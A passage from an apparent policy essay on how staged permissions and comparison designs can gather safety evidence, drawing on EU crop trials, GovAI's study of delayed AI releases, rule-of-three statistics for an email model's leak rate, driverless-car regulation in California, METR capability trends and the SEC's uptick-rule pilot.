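The experiments of the 1970s took place indoors and provided little evidence about how modified organisms would behave outside, which the National Academies still listed as an open question. Europe faced this question in the 1990s with genetically modified crops. Before a company could sell a modified plant, it had to test the plant in small field trials, which provided much of the safety information that regulators received. The company notified the national authority about the trials, and the authority sent a summary to the European Commission.

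In October 1998 the European Union approved its last genetically modified crop for planting before approvals halted. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, Italy, Luxembourg, France and Greece agreed to suspend all new approvals until the Union had stricter law on safety, labelling and tracing. Germany and Belgium joined them in 2001. Approvals resumed in May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn.

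The ministers had stopped sales, but companies and universities could still ask to run trials. Even so, trial notifications fell by 76 per cent between 1998 and 2001, according to an analysis of the Commission's database in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004). A Nature Biotechnology report, reposted by the campaign group GMWatch as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, gives 254 notifications in 1998, 61 in 2001 and an estimated 33 in 2002. The United States was receiving between 900 and 1,100 a year.

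The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. An American trial needs a new notification every year, while a European notification could cover several years, 2.6 on average, so the number of European fields under trial probably fell more slowly than the number of notifications. Lheureux and Menrad also assumed that every notified trial took place. None of this explains the three-quarters fall in Europe or the absence of a comparable fall in America.

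The halt could have caused the collapse without forbidding a single trial. Companies, nearly all of them large, filed 71 per cent of the notifications, and they mostly tested crops grown widely in Europe, such as maize, oilseed rape and sugar beet. Firms pay for these trials because the results may get a plant approved, and they stop when nobody can say whether approval will ever come. A veto gives companies a reason to test only if they believe that a good result will lead to permission.

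Other explanations fit the timing about as well. European shoppers were hostile to modified food, which helped to produce the halt. Comparing Europe with the United States can't separate the effects of the halt from those of the hostility, because Europe had both. A 2003 Commission study named legal uncertainty as the main cause, according to *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* from CORDIS, the Commission's research news service. The figures behind that finding are less decisive. Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* reported that 39 per cent of the organisations surveyed had cancelled research projects in the previous four years, and Times Higher Education's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* (2003) reported that about 22 per cent gave legal uncertainty as the main reason.

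Protesters were also destroying trial plots. Environment Daily, in *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004), reported that fear of this was still discouraging trials, and that trial notifications in most member states kept falling after the revised law came into force in 2001. That counts against the idea that firms were only waiting for clearer rules. But approvals had not restarted by then, so firms still had no market to test for. The halt in approvals probably explains a good part of the fall in trials, though nobody has shown how much.

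The loss also varied with who was doing the testing. Companies mostly tested their own products and could do so elsewhere. Public institutes and universities filed only 16 per cent of the notifications, but they tested a much wider range of plants, including fruit, flowers and trees. Lheureux and Menrad feared that young researchers would leave and that Europe would lack the expertise to judge the crops once the law was settled. If so, a halt meant to leave time for better rules would have left fewer people able to write and apply them.

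### Britain's split fields

During the same halt, Britain ran the Farm Scale Evaluations, then the largest study of its kind. The crops it tested could survive a powerful weedkiller, so a farmer could spray the whole field and kill nearly every other plant. Conservationists feared that this would leave less food for insects and birds. In 1999 the industry agreed not to grow the crops commercially until the government had finished the study, which ran until 2003.

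Researchers divided each field in two and chose at random which half would get the modified crop with its matching weedkiller. The farmer grew an ordinary variety on the other half in the usual way. Soil, weather and the farmer's skill were therefore much the same on both sides. The researchers then counted weeds, weed seeds and insects in each half. They used roughly 60 to 70 fields for each of four crops, more than 250 in all. They had calculated beforehand that about 60 fields per crop would usually be enough to detect a 1.5-fold difference.

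| Crop | Modified half compared with the ordinary half | What the government decided in March 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Beet | Fewer weeds and weed seeds, fewer bees and butterflies | Opposed growing it as managed in the trials |
| Spring oilseed rape | Fewer weeds and weed seeds, fewer butterflies | Opposed growing it as managed in the trials |
| Maize | More weeds and weed seeds, more bees and butterflies at some times of year | Agreed in principle, with conditions |
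| Winter oilseed rape | Similar numbers of weeds overall but fewer broad-leaved ones, fewer bees and butterflies | Results came only in 2005 |

The weedkillers caused these differences, and the inserted genes mattered only because they let farmers change what they sprayed and when. This complicated the maize result, because most farmers had treated their ordinary maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the European Union decided to withdraw just as the results appeared in October 2003. Without atrazine on the ordinary maize, the modified crop's advantage for wildlife might shrink or disappear. The researchers reanalysed the fields and concluded in 2004 that it would shrink but not disappear. The government made its consent conditional on further study of this question.

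Three weeks after the decision, Bayer withdrew the maize, saying that the conditions would make it uneconomic. No British farmer ever grew it commercially.

The evaluations give the strongest reason to doubt that restriction always stops evidence. American farmers had planted weedkiller-resistant crops on millions of hectares since the mid-1990s without anybody running a wildlife study on this scale. Neither farmers nor seed companies had a reason to plant half a field with an unmodified crop and count the beetles. The British government wanted to know how the crops affected wildlife before it allowed sales, and the industry wanted sales, so both had a reason to cooperate. If most farmers had already switched to the new seed, researchers would have struggled to find ordinary fields for comparison. But the evidence came from a study that the government designed and paid for, and the rest of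 Europe restricted the same crops for five years without producing anything like it.

### AI models that reached Europe late

With AI models, the usual complaint is that European law makes people wait for products that Americans already have. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by GovAI, an AI policy research centre, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States or not at all, and gives the most likely reason, judged from public sources.

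GovAI's researchers found that 11 per cent of the releases were late or missing in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. That is about 41 and 26 releases, so the 68 cases they analysed seem to count a release twice when both places were affected. They tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 cases. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, poor support for local languages or an unfinished product, which leaves three unexplained. Meta was the most affected company, with about 26 per cent of its releases late or missing in the EU and about 15 per cent in the UK.

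Data protection law caused most of the delays to frontier AI releases in Europe, particularly through its limits on training models with personal data, and it affected images, sound and live video more than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, a point Figueiredo (2026) makes in the title of *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. This is weak evidence that the Act causes no delays, because its duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and officials could not enforce them until August 2026.

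A company's public explanation is often the best available evidence of why it held a product back, but companies gain from blaming rules they want changed, so attributing the delays to regulation calls for some caution. The study's most telling comparison is between the EU and the UK, which have broadly similar data protection laws. The EU had more delays, and GovAI thinks this is probably because it enforced its law more aggressively and was slow to explain how the law applied to language models. If that is right, some of the delay came from uncertainty, as with the crops, and regulators could have shortened it by answering questions sooner.

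Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, goes further, reporting that the rules are stalling the adoption of AI. GovAI counted releases, giving minor and major ones equal weight, and did not measure how many people used the models. The longest delay it describes for a model that led the field at the time was 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and European software developers could build products on that model from the first day. No leading model arrived late in Britain. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model arrived late in either place, although companies released some others only through trusted access. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be the larger obstacle, citing the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

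Europe loses some evidence when a model is released there late. American use can show that a model invents court cases, but not how well it reads the abbreviations in a Greek hospital's notes or whether Finnish teachers catch its mistakes. European officials also get no complaints about a product that nobody in Europe has. These losses are small for a wait of ten weeks, but they would grow if a model were never released in Europe, or if companies always tuned their safeguards to the places that got it first.

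The same gap can also be useful, because it lets researchers compare a place that has the model with one that doesn't. Suppose a company releases a voice-cloning model in America in January and in Europe in July, and police in both places count frauds committed with cloned voices. Between December and June the American count rises from 100 a month to 150, and the European one from 60 to 80. If the American count would have risen by 20 without the release, as the European one did, the release added about 30 frauds a month in America. If it would have risen by a third, as the European one also did, the release added only about 17. To judge which assumption is more plausible, researchers have to look at earlier months, when neither place had the model.

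Few of GovAI's cases would support such a comparison. Ten weeks is too short for most effects to appear. When Europeans couldn't use Claude 3 Opus in a browser, they could already use it through other companies' products, and people can often reach a blocked service by disguising their location. The reasons for a delay may also matter, because if a company holds back mainly the products that collect the most personal data, the places with and without them also differ in how strictly they protect that data. Most importantly, someone has to measure the same thing in the same way in both places, starting before the first release, and no law required this.

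### Who would have collected the evidence

Someone who says that a restriction is causing a loss of evidence is comparing the world with the restriction to one without it. A reader can test the claim by asking who, if anyone, would have collected the missing evidence without the restriction.

The early restrictions delayed the evidence from the polyoma experiment. Rowe and Martin had designed the experiment, and the NIH was willing to fund it and would have published the results. Rowe and Martin wanted to measure the risk because people were worried about it, so they might well have run the experiment even without any guidelines. The NIH could have shortened the delay by treating the experiment as urgent when it issued the guidelines, finishing the laboratory sooner and dealing with the environmental paperwork before anyone sued.

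If Europe had lifted its halt on genetically modified crops early, seed companies would have resumed testing whether their plants were stable and safe enough to approve, because they needed those results to sell them. They would not have counted butterflies in split fields, and that evidence would probably have been harder to get.

The developer is the most likely to collect evidence about an AI model, but its records help regulators only if it has to hand them over. A company that objects to a limited release because officials need evidence from wider use should be able to say which records it would keep, who would analyse them, when the results would be ready and which officials would receive them. If it can, the designer may be able to allow that study while keeping the restriction in place. If it can't, wider access would probably teach the regulator little, and the designer has to commission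 the work, as the British government did.

The designer should also ask whether someone already knows the answer. The specialists at Falmouth could have told the NIH much the same about *E. coli* K-12 a year earlier, before it issued the guidelines.

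## Setting the question, the size of a stage and the rule for the next one

If nobody already knows the answer, the designer has to phrase the question so that a number could answer it. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that reads and sends email for office staff. The designer could ask in how many sessions per million the model sends confidential information to an outsider when ordinary employees let it handle their mail, where a session is one continuous spell of work with the model. This is better than asking whether the model is safe for office work, because officials could read almost any result as a yes to that question.

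Because the question is about ordinary employees, the developer's own engineers would make a poor first stage. They know how the model tends to behave and would catch mistakes that an accounts clerk would miss.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a leak. Counting complaints would give far too low a number, since most people who receive a stray attachment delete it and say nothing. The permission could instead require software that checks every outgoing message for material the employer has marked confidential, with outside reviewers judging the messages it flags. This count would miss leaks of unmarked material, and the designer should admit that at the start.

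The designer then has to state which result would change the decision. If officials would open the next stage at either 3 or 30 leaks per million sessions, they have no reason to run a stage large enough to tell those rates apart. Suppose they decide to refuse to open it above 3 per million. They might base that limit on how often employees misdirect confidential mail without the model, which they would need a comparison group to measure.

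### How many sessions are enough

Suppose the stage ends without a single leak. The true rate is probably not zero, so the regulator needs to know how high it could be. If each session independently has a chance p of producing a leak, the chance of n sessions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n uses with no events, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run would have had less than a one in twenty chance of happening. A regulator who wants to cut that to one in a hundred should use 4.6/n.

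The twelve hospitals in the earlier example, which used a diagnostic model 40 times without a serious error, could therefore rule out only error rates above about 7 per cent.

If 200 organisations each run 5,000 sessions with the email model, and none of the million sessions produces a leak, the bound on the leak rate is 3 per million. At general release, with 100 million sessions a day, a rate of 3 per million would still mean 300 leaks a day.

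The bound is more useful for judging the next stage than for judging general release. If officials can tolerate H leaks in total during the next stage, they can follow a clean stage of n sessions with one of up to H × n / 3 sessions. With H at 30, each stage can be ten times as large as the clean stage before it. Two more clean stages, of 10 million and then 100 million sessions, would bring the bound down to 3 leaks a day at general release.

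All of this assumes that the monitoring software catches every leak. If it catches only half, twice as many leaks could produce the same count of zero, so the bound doubles to 6 per million, or 600 a day. In general, the bound is 3/(n × s), where s is the share of incidents that monitoring catches. The designer can estimate s by planting fake leaks, for example by having staff put marked dummy documents in outgoing mail and counting how many the software flags. Real leaks may be harder to spot than planted ones, so this estimate will tend to be too high.

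A test that permits no leaks can also fail good models. If a model's true rate is 1 leak per million sessions, a third of the rate the regulator allows, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing a million sessions without a leak, so it will probably fail. Officials can fix this by making the stage bigger and allowing a few leaks.

| Leaks the test permits | Sessions needed for a bound of 3 per million | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1 per million passes |
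|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 million | 37% |
| 1 | 1.58 million | 53% |
| 2 | 2.10 million | 65% |
| 3 | 2.58 million | 74% |
| 4 | 3.05 million | 81% |

In every row, a model whose true rate is exactly 3 per million has a 5 per cent chance of passing. Tripling the stage therefore doesn't change how well the public is protected. It mainly helps the developer, which is a fair argument for asking the developer to find the extra users.

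### When the formula misleads

A system's record of running without failures is evidence about its future only if the system and the way people use it stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini makes this point about cars. Early stages of AI permissions break this condition in several ways.

Sessions in one organisation are not independent. If the email model leaks only when it works with a particular archive program, and 1 per cent of organisations use that program, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of the 200 does. The million sessions would then contain no information about the fault. Spreading the same million over 2,000 organisations, with 500 sessions each, would make it almost certain that some of them use the program.

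A single cause can also produce many failures at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). One emergency dispatcher who called the company waited on hold for 53 minutes. Counting stops on streets with working signals could not have predicted what happened that day.

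The formula cannot estimate the risk of misuse from vetted users' sessions, because n must count attempts at misuse and these users are not attackers. If nobody in the 200 organisations tried to make the model write a fraudulent invoice, n is zero, however many sessions they ran. Hired testers can supply some attempts by attacking the model, but the resulting rate would still mislead, because a criminal who finds a method that works will repeat it and pass it on. A more useful measure is how many hours skilled testers need to find such a method.

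Rates also change as users learn. In the first weeks employees read every draft before the model sends it, but by the third month many have stopped. If only 200,000 of the million sessions came from people with more than two months' experience, the bound for those users is 15 per million, and they will make up most of general release. Learning can also lower the rate, as people find out which jobs the model does badly and stop giving it those. The designer can't know in advance which effect will be larger, so the permission should require the developer to record how long each user has had the model.

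### Driverless cars and the limits of mileage

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of staged permission for software. California has allowed tests with a driver at the wheel since 2014 and without one since April 2018, and it requires a further permit to offer the service to the public.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than the rate on American roads, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Using the exact form of the rule of three, it finds that the cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles,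 and two deaths raise it to nearly 580 million.

Showing an improvement takes many more miles. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, about 5 billion miles of testing would give a 50 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and an 80 per cent chance would take 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. They wanted simulation and other laboratory methods, pilot studies, and rules that regulators would revise on a schedule as evidence came in.

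Their figures show that more common harms take far fewer miles to test. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough, which the same fleet could drive in two months. A designer who can't measure the worst harm can often measure a milder one that has the same causes. The substitution is safe only if the two harms rise and fall together. A car that brakes hard to avoid small collisions might reduce scrapes without reducing deaths.

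By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the RAND figure. The company still publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it judges the mileage too small to show a difference, but the mileage is enough to compare other harms. Over that distance its cars were in about 183 crashes that caused an injury, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers on similar streets. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the numbers were about 3 and 58. Because these gaps are so wide, establishing them took far fewer miles than RAND's calculation for a 20 per cent improvement would suggest. Waymo explains in its notes on method that certainty depends mostly on the number of crashes in its own fleet and the size of the difference, and hardly at all on the billions more miles that people drive.

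The company relies partly on simulation for evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Simulated drivers may not behave like real ones, so the result supports the road data but does not replace them.

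The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, published an outside check in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. In Austin, where the cars had driven little, their crash rate was 4 per cent higher than for people, but that result is too uncertain to mean much. In San Francisco it was 35 per cent lower, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there over a longer period. Both figures can be right because they count different things. If a permission required only "fewer crashes", the company could choose either measure.

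The institute's researchers spent much of their effort on definitions. Companies had to report scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report, and only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged were serious enough to compare with police records. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. The data included 50 comparable crashes by cars from Cruise, a rival company, but without its mileage nobody could tell whether that number was high or low.

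### What California asked companies to count

For years the best-known number about driverless cars in California was the disengagement count. Under the 2018 rules, a company testing its cars had to report each year how far they had driven and how often the automation had switched off because it had failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety. The count was a poor measure of danger, because a nervous driver who takes over at every junction raises it without any fault in the car, and a company can lower it by testing on quiet suburban roads. The requirement also applied only to testing permits, so the reports ended when the public started using the service, which is when officials most needed data.

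The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the count in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. Companies must now report crashes under every kind of permit, along with total miles, driving system failures, and each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. The DMV had previously learned of such stoppages from social media and news reports. Reports on them must include how long the car blocked the road, whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same moment. The last item would have captured the stoppages during the December power cut.

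Hard braking is another new measure. Companies with testing permits must report every time a car on a road with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer. This definition is a good model for other permissions because two companies applying it to the same drive should get the same count. Hard braking is also far more common than injury, so a short stage can measure it. It has a plausible link to harm, since rear-end collisions made up 58 per cent of the driverless car crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022.

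The 2026 rules also set how far a vehicle must travel before it can move up a stage. An ordinary car needs 50,000 miles with a test driver before its maker can get a permit to run it without one. A heavy truck needs 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one before it can enter commercial service, and at least 100,000 of each 500,000 must be in California.

By the rule of three, even if a car drove its 50,000 miles without a crash, the upper bound would be 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles, about thirty times the rate of 190 that RAND gave for human drivers. For a truck with no crashes in its first 500,000 miles, the bound would be about three times that rate. These distances show little more than that a company has some experience, so the case for moving to the next stage has to rest on something else. Covington's *California’s new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment*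 (2026) notes that the rules also impose safety-case duties on every manufacturer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Deciding in advance what happens next

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services separately from the DMV, allowed Cruise to run its driverless taxis commercially at all hours. Within days, the cars had frozen at junctions and blocked emergency crews, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke the permit. It thought that too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

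On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked the person into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to run without a driver, and the service closed permanently. The number of miles Cruise had driven was irrelevant to the suspension, because one event had revealed a dangerous behaviour and the alleged concealment gave officials a reason to doubt the company's other evidence.

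Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a person in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift the restriction by sending data on how it has fixed the problem. This lets officials respond to moderate problems, which are likely to be more common than disasters.

A designer can also decide before the stage begins which result will trigger each response. For the email model, with a stage of 3.05 million sessions and monitoring that catches every leak, the rule might look like this.

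| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 leaks | Widen to the next stage |
| 5 to 14 leaks | Hold at the present size, look for the cause and count again |
| 15 leaks or more | Withdraw the model or return it to the previous stage |
| One leak of a kind the permission lists as severe, or evidence of concealment | Suspend at once and investigate |
| Records missing or too few sessions | Hold, then narrow after a set time |

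With 4 leaks or fewer, the regulator can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3 per million. With 15 or more, it can be about as confident that the rate is above 3 per million. A count from 5 to 14 is inconclusive, so the regulator should hold. If the developer fixes the fault during the hold, the count should start again from zero, because the earlier sessions used the model before the fix.

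If these numbers are not fixed early, officials who have already promised a launch date will find reasons why 7 leaks are as good as 4, and officials frightened by a newspaper story will find reasons why 2 are too many. When the numbers are set early, nobody knows which side the threshold will favour, so the argument about it is more likely to concern the public's tolerance for leaks. The stage may still turn up something nobody thought to list, so the regulator should be able to depart from the table as long as it publishes its reason.

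The last row matters most, because permissions tend to leave it out. A permission that widens automatically on a set date rewards a developer for sending nothing. If the developer withholds its records, the permission should keep it at the current stage and, after perhaps 30 days, cut the number of users, so that withholding records hurts the developer more than reporting bad results would. But the regulator may also fail to respond, since it rarely gets blamed for a product that people never received. For harms that officials can reverse, the designer might let the next stage open if officials have had complete records for 60 days and haven't acted on them. For harms they can't reverse, the regulator's silence should never count as consent, and the developer can fairly demand no more than a published explanation of the delay.

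When the records are complete but hardly anybody used the product, as in the hospitals with 40 uses in a year, neither side is at fault. Holding for another year would only produce another 40 uses, so the rule should have officials revise the conditions that kept use low. They might admit more hospitals, or require one doctor's countersignature instead of two while an independent team checks a sample of cases.

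### Why early looks need stricter thresholds

A developer whose model has run 1 million sessions without a leak will ask to move up immediately instead of waiting for 3.05 million. That seems reasonable, since that record passes the test in the first row of the earlier table. The problem arises if the regulator tries each row in turn and widens at the first success. It would widen after 1 million sessions if there were no leaks, after 1.58 million if there was at most one, and so on down the table.

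A model with a true rate of exactly 3 per million has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one of these tests. It has about a 12 per cent chance of passing at least one of the five, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. Repeated testing therefore more than doubles the regulator's risk of widening access to a bad model, even if nobody cheats.

The simplest solution is to look once, at a time fixed in advance. If that is too slow, the designer can divide the 5 per cent among the planned looks. With five looks, each gets 1 per cent, and the multiplier in the rule of three rises from 3 to 4.6. Moving up would then require a clean run of 1.54 million sessions. An equal split is somewhat stricter than necessary, because a model that does well at one look will usually do well at the next. Statisticians who monitor drug trials have more efficient schedules. The same arithmetic applies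 to a permission with twenty questions, or to a developer that splits its users into twenty groups and reports on the one with the best record.

Officials can, however, check daily for signs that a model should be pulled back, because a false alarm leads only to a pause, while a false pass exposes many more people. A pause is still a setback, as Pony.ai found. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit for driverless testing after one of its cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. Federal investigators later traced the crash to a rare rounding error that affected only three vehicles and that the company had already corrected. By late 2022, the DMV had let the company resume testing with a safety driver on board.

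### When the model changes before the stage ends

AI developers replace their models within months, so a long stage can outlast the model under test. The research organisation METR tracks how fast models improve by measuring their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that the time horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows roughly tenfold during a year-long stage. If the best model can do three-hour tasks when the stage opens, its successors may be doing thirty-hour tasks when the regulator reads the results.

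The exact multiple is uncertain. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of about 131 days for models since 2023, which would mean a sevenfold rise in a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 10 per cent error in the 3.6-month figure would put the yearly rise between eightfold and thirteenfold. A tenfold longer task does not mean ten times the danger, but it does mean that people will give the model different work, such as running a whole mailbox for a week instead of drafting replies.

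This favours short stages with many users over long ones with few. A million sessions a month for three months gives the email regulator nearly the same statistical evidence as 250,000 a month for a year, and the model will have fallen behind by less than one doubling instead of more than three. The exceptions are harms that take time to appear, such as lost skills, because adding users does not shorten the wait. For those, the regulator should plan to study a series of models and ask what happens to people who rely on whichever one is current.

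Evidence about people and institutions carries over to a successor model better than other evidence does. If employees stop reading drafts after two months, they will probably stop with the next model too, and perhaps sooner. The definitions, the reporting channels and the figures for how often employees themselves misdirect mail also stay useful. The share of leaks that the monitoring software catches needs to be measured again, since a new model may make kinds of mistakes that the software has not been tested on.

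Officials should assume that a new model can do whatever its predecessor could, such as finding a serious flaw in a bank's software, but the predecessor's failure at a task is not evidence that the new model will fail. A successor should therefore go through laboratory tests for dangerous abilities before it inherits any of its predecessor's access. Its resistance to attack also needs testing, because new training can fix one weakness and introduce another.

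Error rates are the hardest case. Waymo pools crashes from all its software releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few to judge any one release. It says researchers studying earlier car safety systems did much the same. Pooling is a fair way to measure the whole service's effect on road safety, but a poor way to check the latest release. If a new version had driven only 5 million of the 271 million miles and caused injuries at twice the usual rate, it would have added three or four extra crashes to a total of about 183, too small an increase to notice. Waymo checks each new version separately, testing it against set criteria before release.

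Officials can use the same division for an AI permission, with a discount for old evidence. Suppose the old email model ran 3 million sessions without a leak. With the customers' consent, testers replay a sample of those sessions through the new model, and it behaves much the same. Officials might then count each old session as a tenth of a new one, which gives the developer credit for 300,000. The new model would need 700,000 clean sessions, instead of a million, to reach a bound of 3 per million. If the replay showed large differences, the developer would get no credit.

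The figure of a tenth is a judgement. The designer should set it before the successor exists, because afterwards the developer will argue for a higher figure, such as a half, and its critics will argue for zero. The permission also needs a list of changes that make a model count as a successor, including a new training run, a connection to new tools and the removal of a safeguard. Allowing the email model to delete messages as well as send them would be enough to start a new count.

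## Building a comparison into the permission

As with the water companies' intrusions, officials need a comparison group to work out how many leaks the email model caused, even if their count of leaks is perfect. Suppose the organisations in the first stage leak confidential mail 3 times per million sessions. If similar organisations without the model leak it 5 times over the same amount of work, access has reduced leaks. If they leak it once, access has tripled them.

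Organisations that never applied make a poor comparison group, because those that volunteer for a trial often have well-run computer departments and might have leaked less anyway. How similar the two groups are depends on how officials decide who enters the trial.

### Choosing who gets in

The most reliable method is a lottery. The regulator lists every eligible applicant, admits half of them by lot and counts incidents in both halves. The two halves then contain roughly the same mix of careful and careless organisations, and a wave of attacks affects both alike. Any difference comes from access or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. The comparison has to include everyone the lottery admitted, even those who never opened the model, because they are unlikely to be typical.

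Applicants dislike a lottery that leaves half of them with nothing, so officials can instead draw lots for the order of admission. Suppose 1,200 local councils apply for a model that finds security flaws and enter in four waves of 300, three months apart. For nine months, the last wave serves as a comparison for the first. After that every council has the model, so this design misses harms that take longer to appear, such as lost skills. Councils that know their date may also put off buying another tool while they wait, which would make the model look better than it is.

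Sometimes a whole region or sector has to start together, as when ambulance dispatchers who hand calls to one another need the same system. Officials can then allow the system in some regions before others and compare how much each region changes, as in the earlier example of cloned voices in America and Europe. This works if the regions would otherwise have changed by similar amounts. Officials tend to start where they expect things to go well, so they should draw lots for the order of regions if they can. They also need a good number of regions, because with only two, a strike in one could account for the whole difference.

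If the developer has already picked the users, the evaluator can only compare them with similar outsiders. The evaluator might pair each admitted bank with others of the same size that run the same software and have a similar history of intrusions. But matching works only on recorded traits. Two banks may have identical records when only one has a security chief who pushed for access, and that person may affect the bank's security more than the model does. The best outsiders for comparison are therefore eligible applicants the programme hasn't admitted yet, because they also wanted to join.

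### How many people a comparison takes

Suppose that each year 1 in 10,000 people who manage their savings without an AI adviser lose them to fraud, and officials want to know whether access to such an adviser doubles the rate to 2 in 10,000. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. The 1.96 keeps the chance of announcing a difference that isn't there to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. The answer is about 235,000 people per group, or 470,000 in all, followed for a year. They would produce only about 70 cases of fraud, roughly 24 in one group and 47 in the other.

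The number of people needed depends on how common the harm is, how large a change officials want to detect, and how many of the admitted people use the adviser. If the harm were ten times as common, detecting a doubling would take about 23,500 people per group. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.2 per 10,000 would take about 4.3 million per group. If only half of the admitted people use the adviser, the rate in their group rises to 1.5 per 10,000 instead of 2, and each group needs about 785,000 people.

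Randomising whole organisations also increases the sample needed, because colleagues share software, training and managers. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each organisation and ρ measures how alike they are on a scale from 0 to 1. With 500 people in each organisation, a ρ of only 0.002 doubles the sample to 470,000 people per group, or 940 organisations.

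The comparison group and the admitted group can differ in size. If the police already record this kind of fraud, officials can follow a million people without access at little extra cost, and about 170,000 people with access would then be enough. Enlarging the comparison group further would hardly help, because about 157,000 people would need access even if the comparison group were unlimited.

A stage that cannot reach such numbers can still compare a more common outcome, such as the share of people who send money to an account the adviser should have flagged. Twenty users, the number with early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, are too few for almost any comparison, because one careless firm could decide the result.

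### Two experiments on the stock market

Stock markets are well suited to such comparisons, because thousands of companies' shares trade every day under the same rules and the exchanges record every trade. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, decided to test an old limit on short selling. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later for less. The limit, called the uptick rule, broadly stopped them from selling below the previous price, to keep them from driving a falling share down further.

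The SEC suspended the rule on 2 May 2005 for one third of the Russell 3000, an index of the largest American companies, according to *The Uptick Rule of Short Sale Regulation*. It ranked the companies by trading volume and exempted every third one, so the exempt shares and the others were much alike. The SEC had said it wanted data to help it decide whether to remove the rule for some or all shares or, if it kept the rule, to apply it to more of them, according to its *Amendments to Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2006).

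The SEC's *Short sale price test; amendments* explains that the agency moved the pilot's end date from April 2006 to August 2007 so that the exempt shares would stay exempt while staff finished the analysis. The staff found fairly modest effects on trading. The SEC (2006) reported that nine of the 12 outside experts at a public meeting explicitly supported removing the limits and the other three gave no direct opinion. The SEC abolished the rule for every share in July 2007.

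The pilot led directly to the repeal, but it could not have predicted two things that followed. *Unshackling Short Sellers* found that short selling rose markedly, even in the shares that had been exempt for two years, and trading became slightly harder. One plausible explanation is that some traders sell hundreds of companies' shares at once, which was awkward while the rule still covered most of them. A trial on part of a market can miss effects that depend on everybody having the same freedom.

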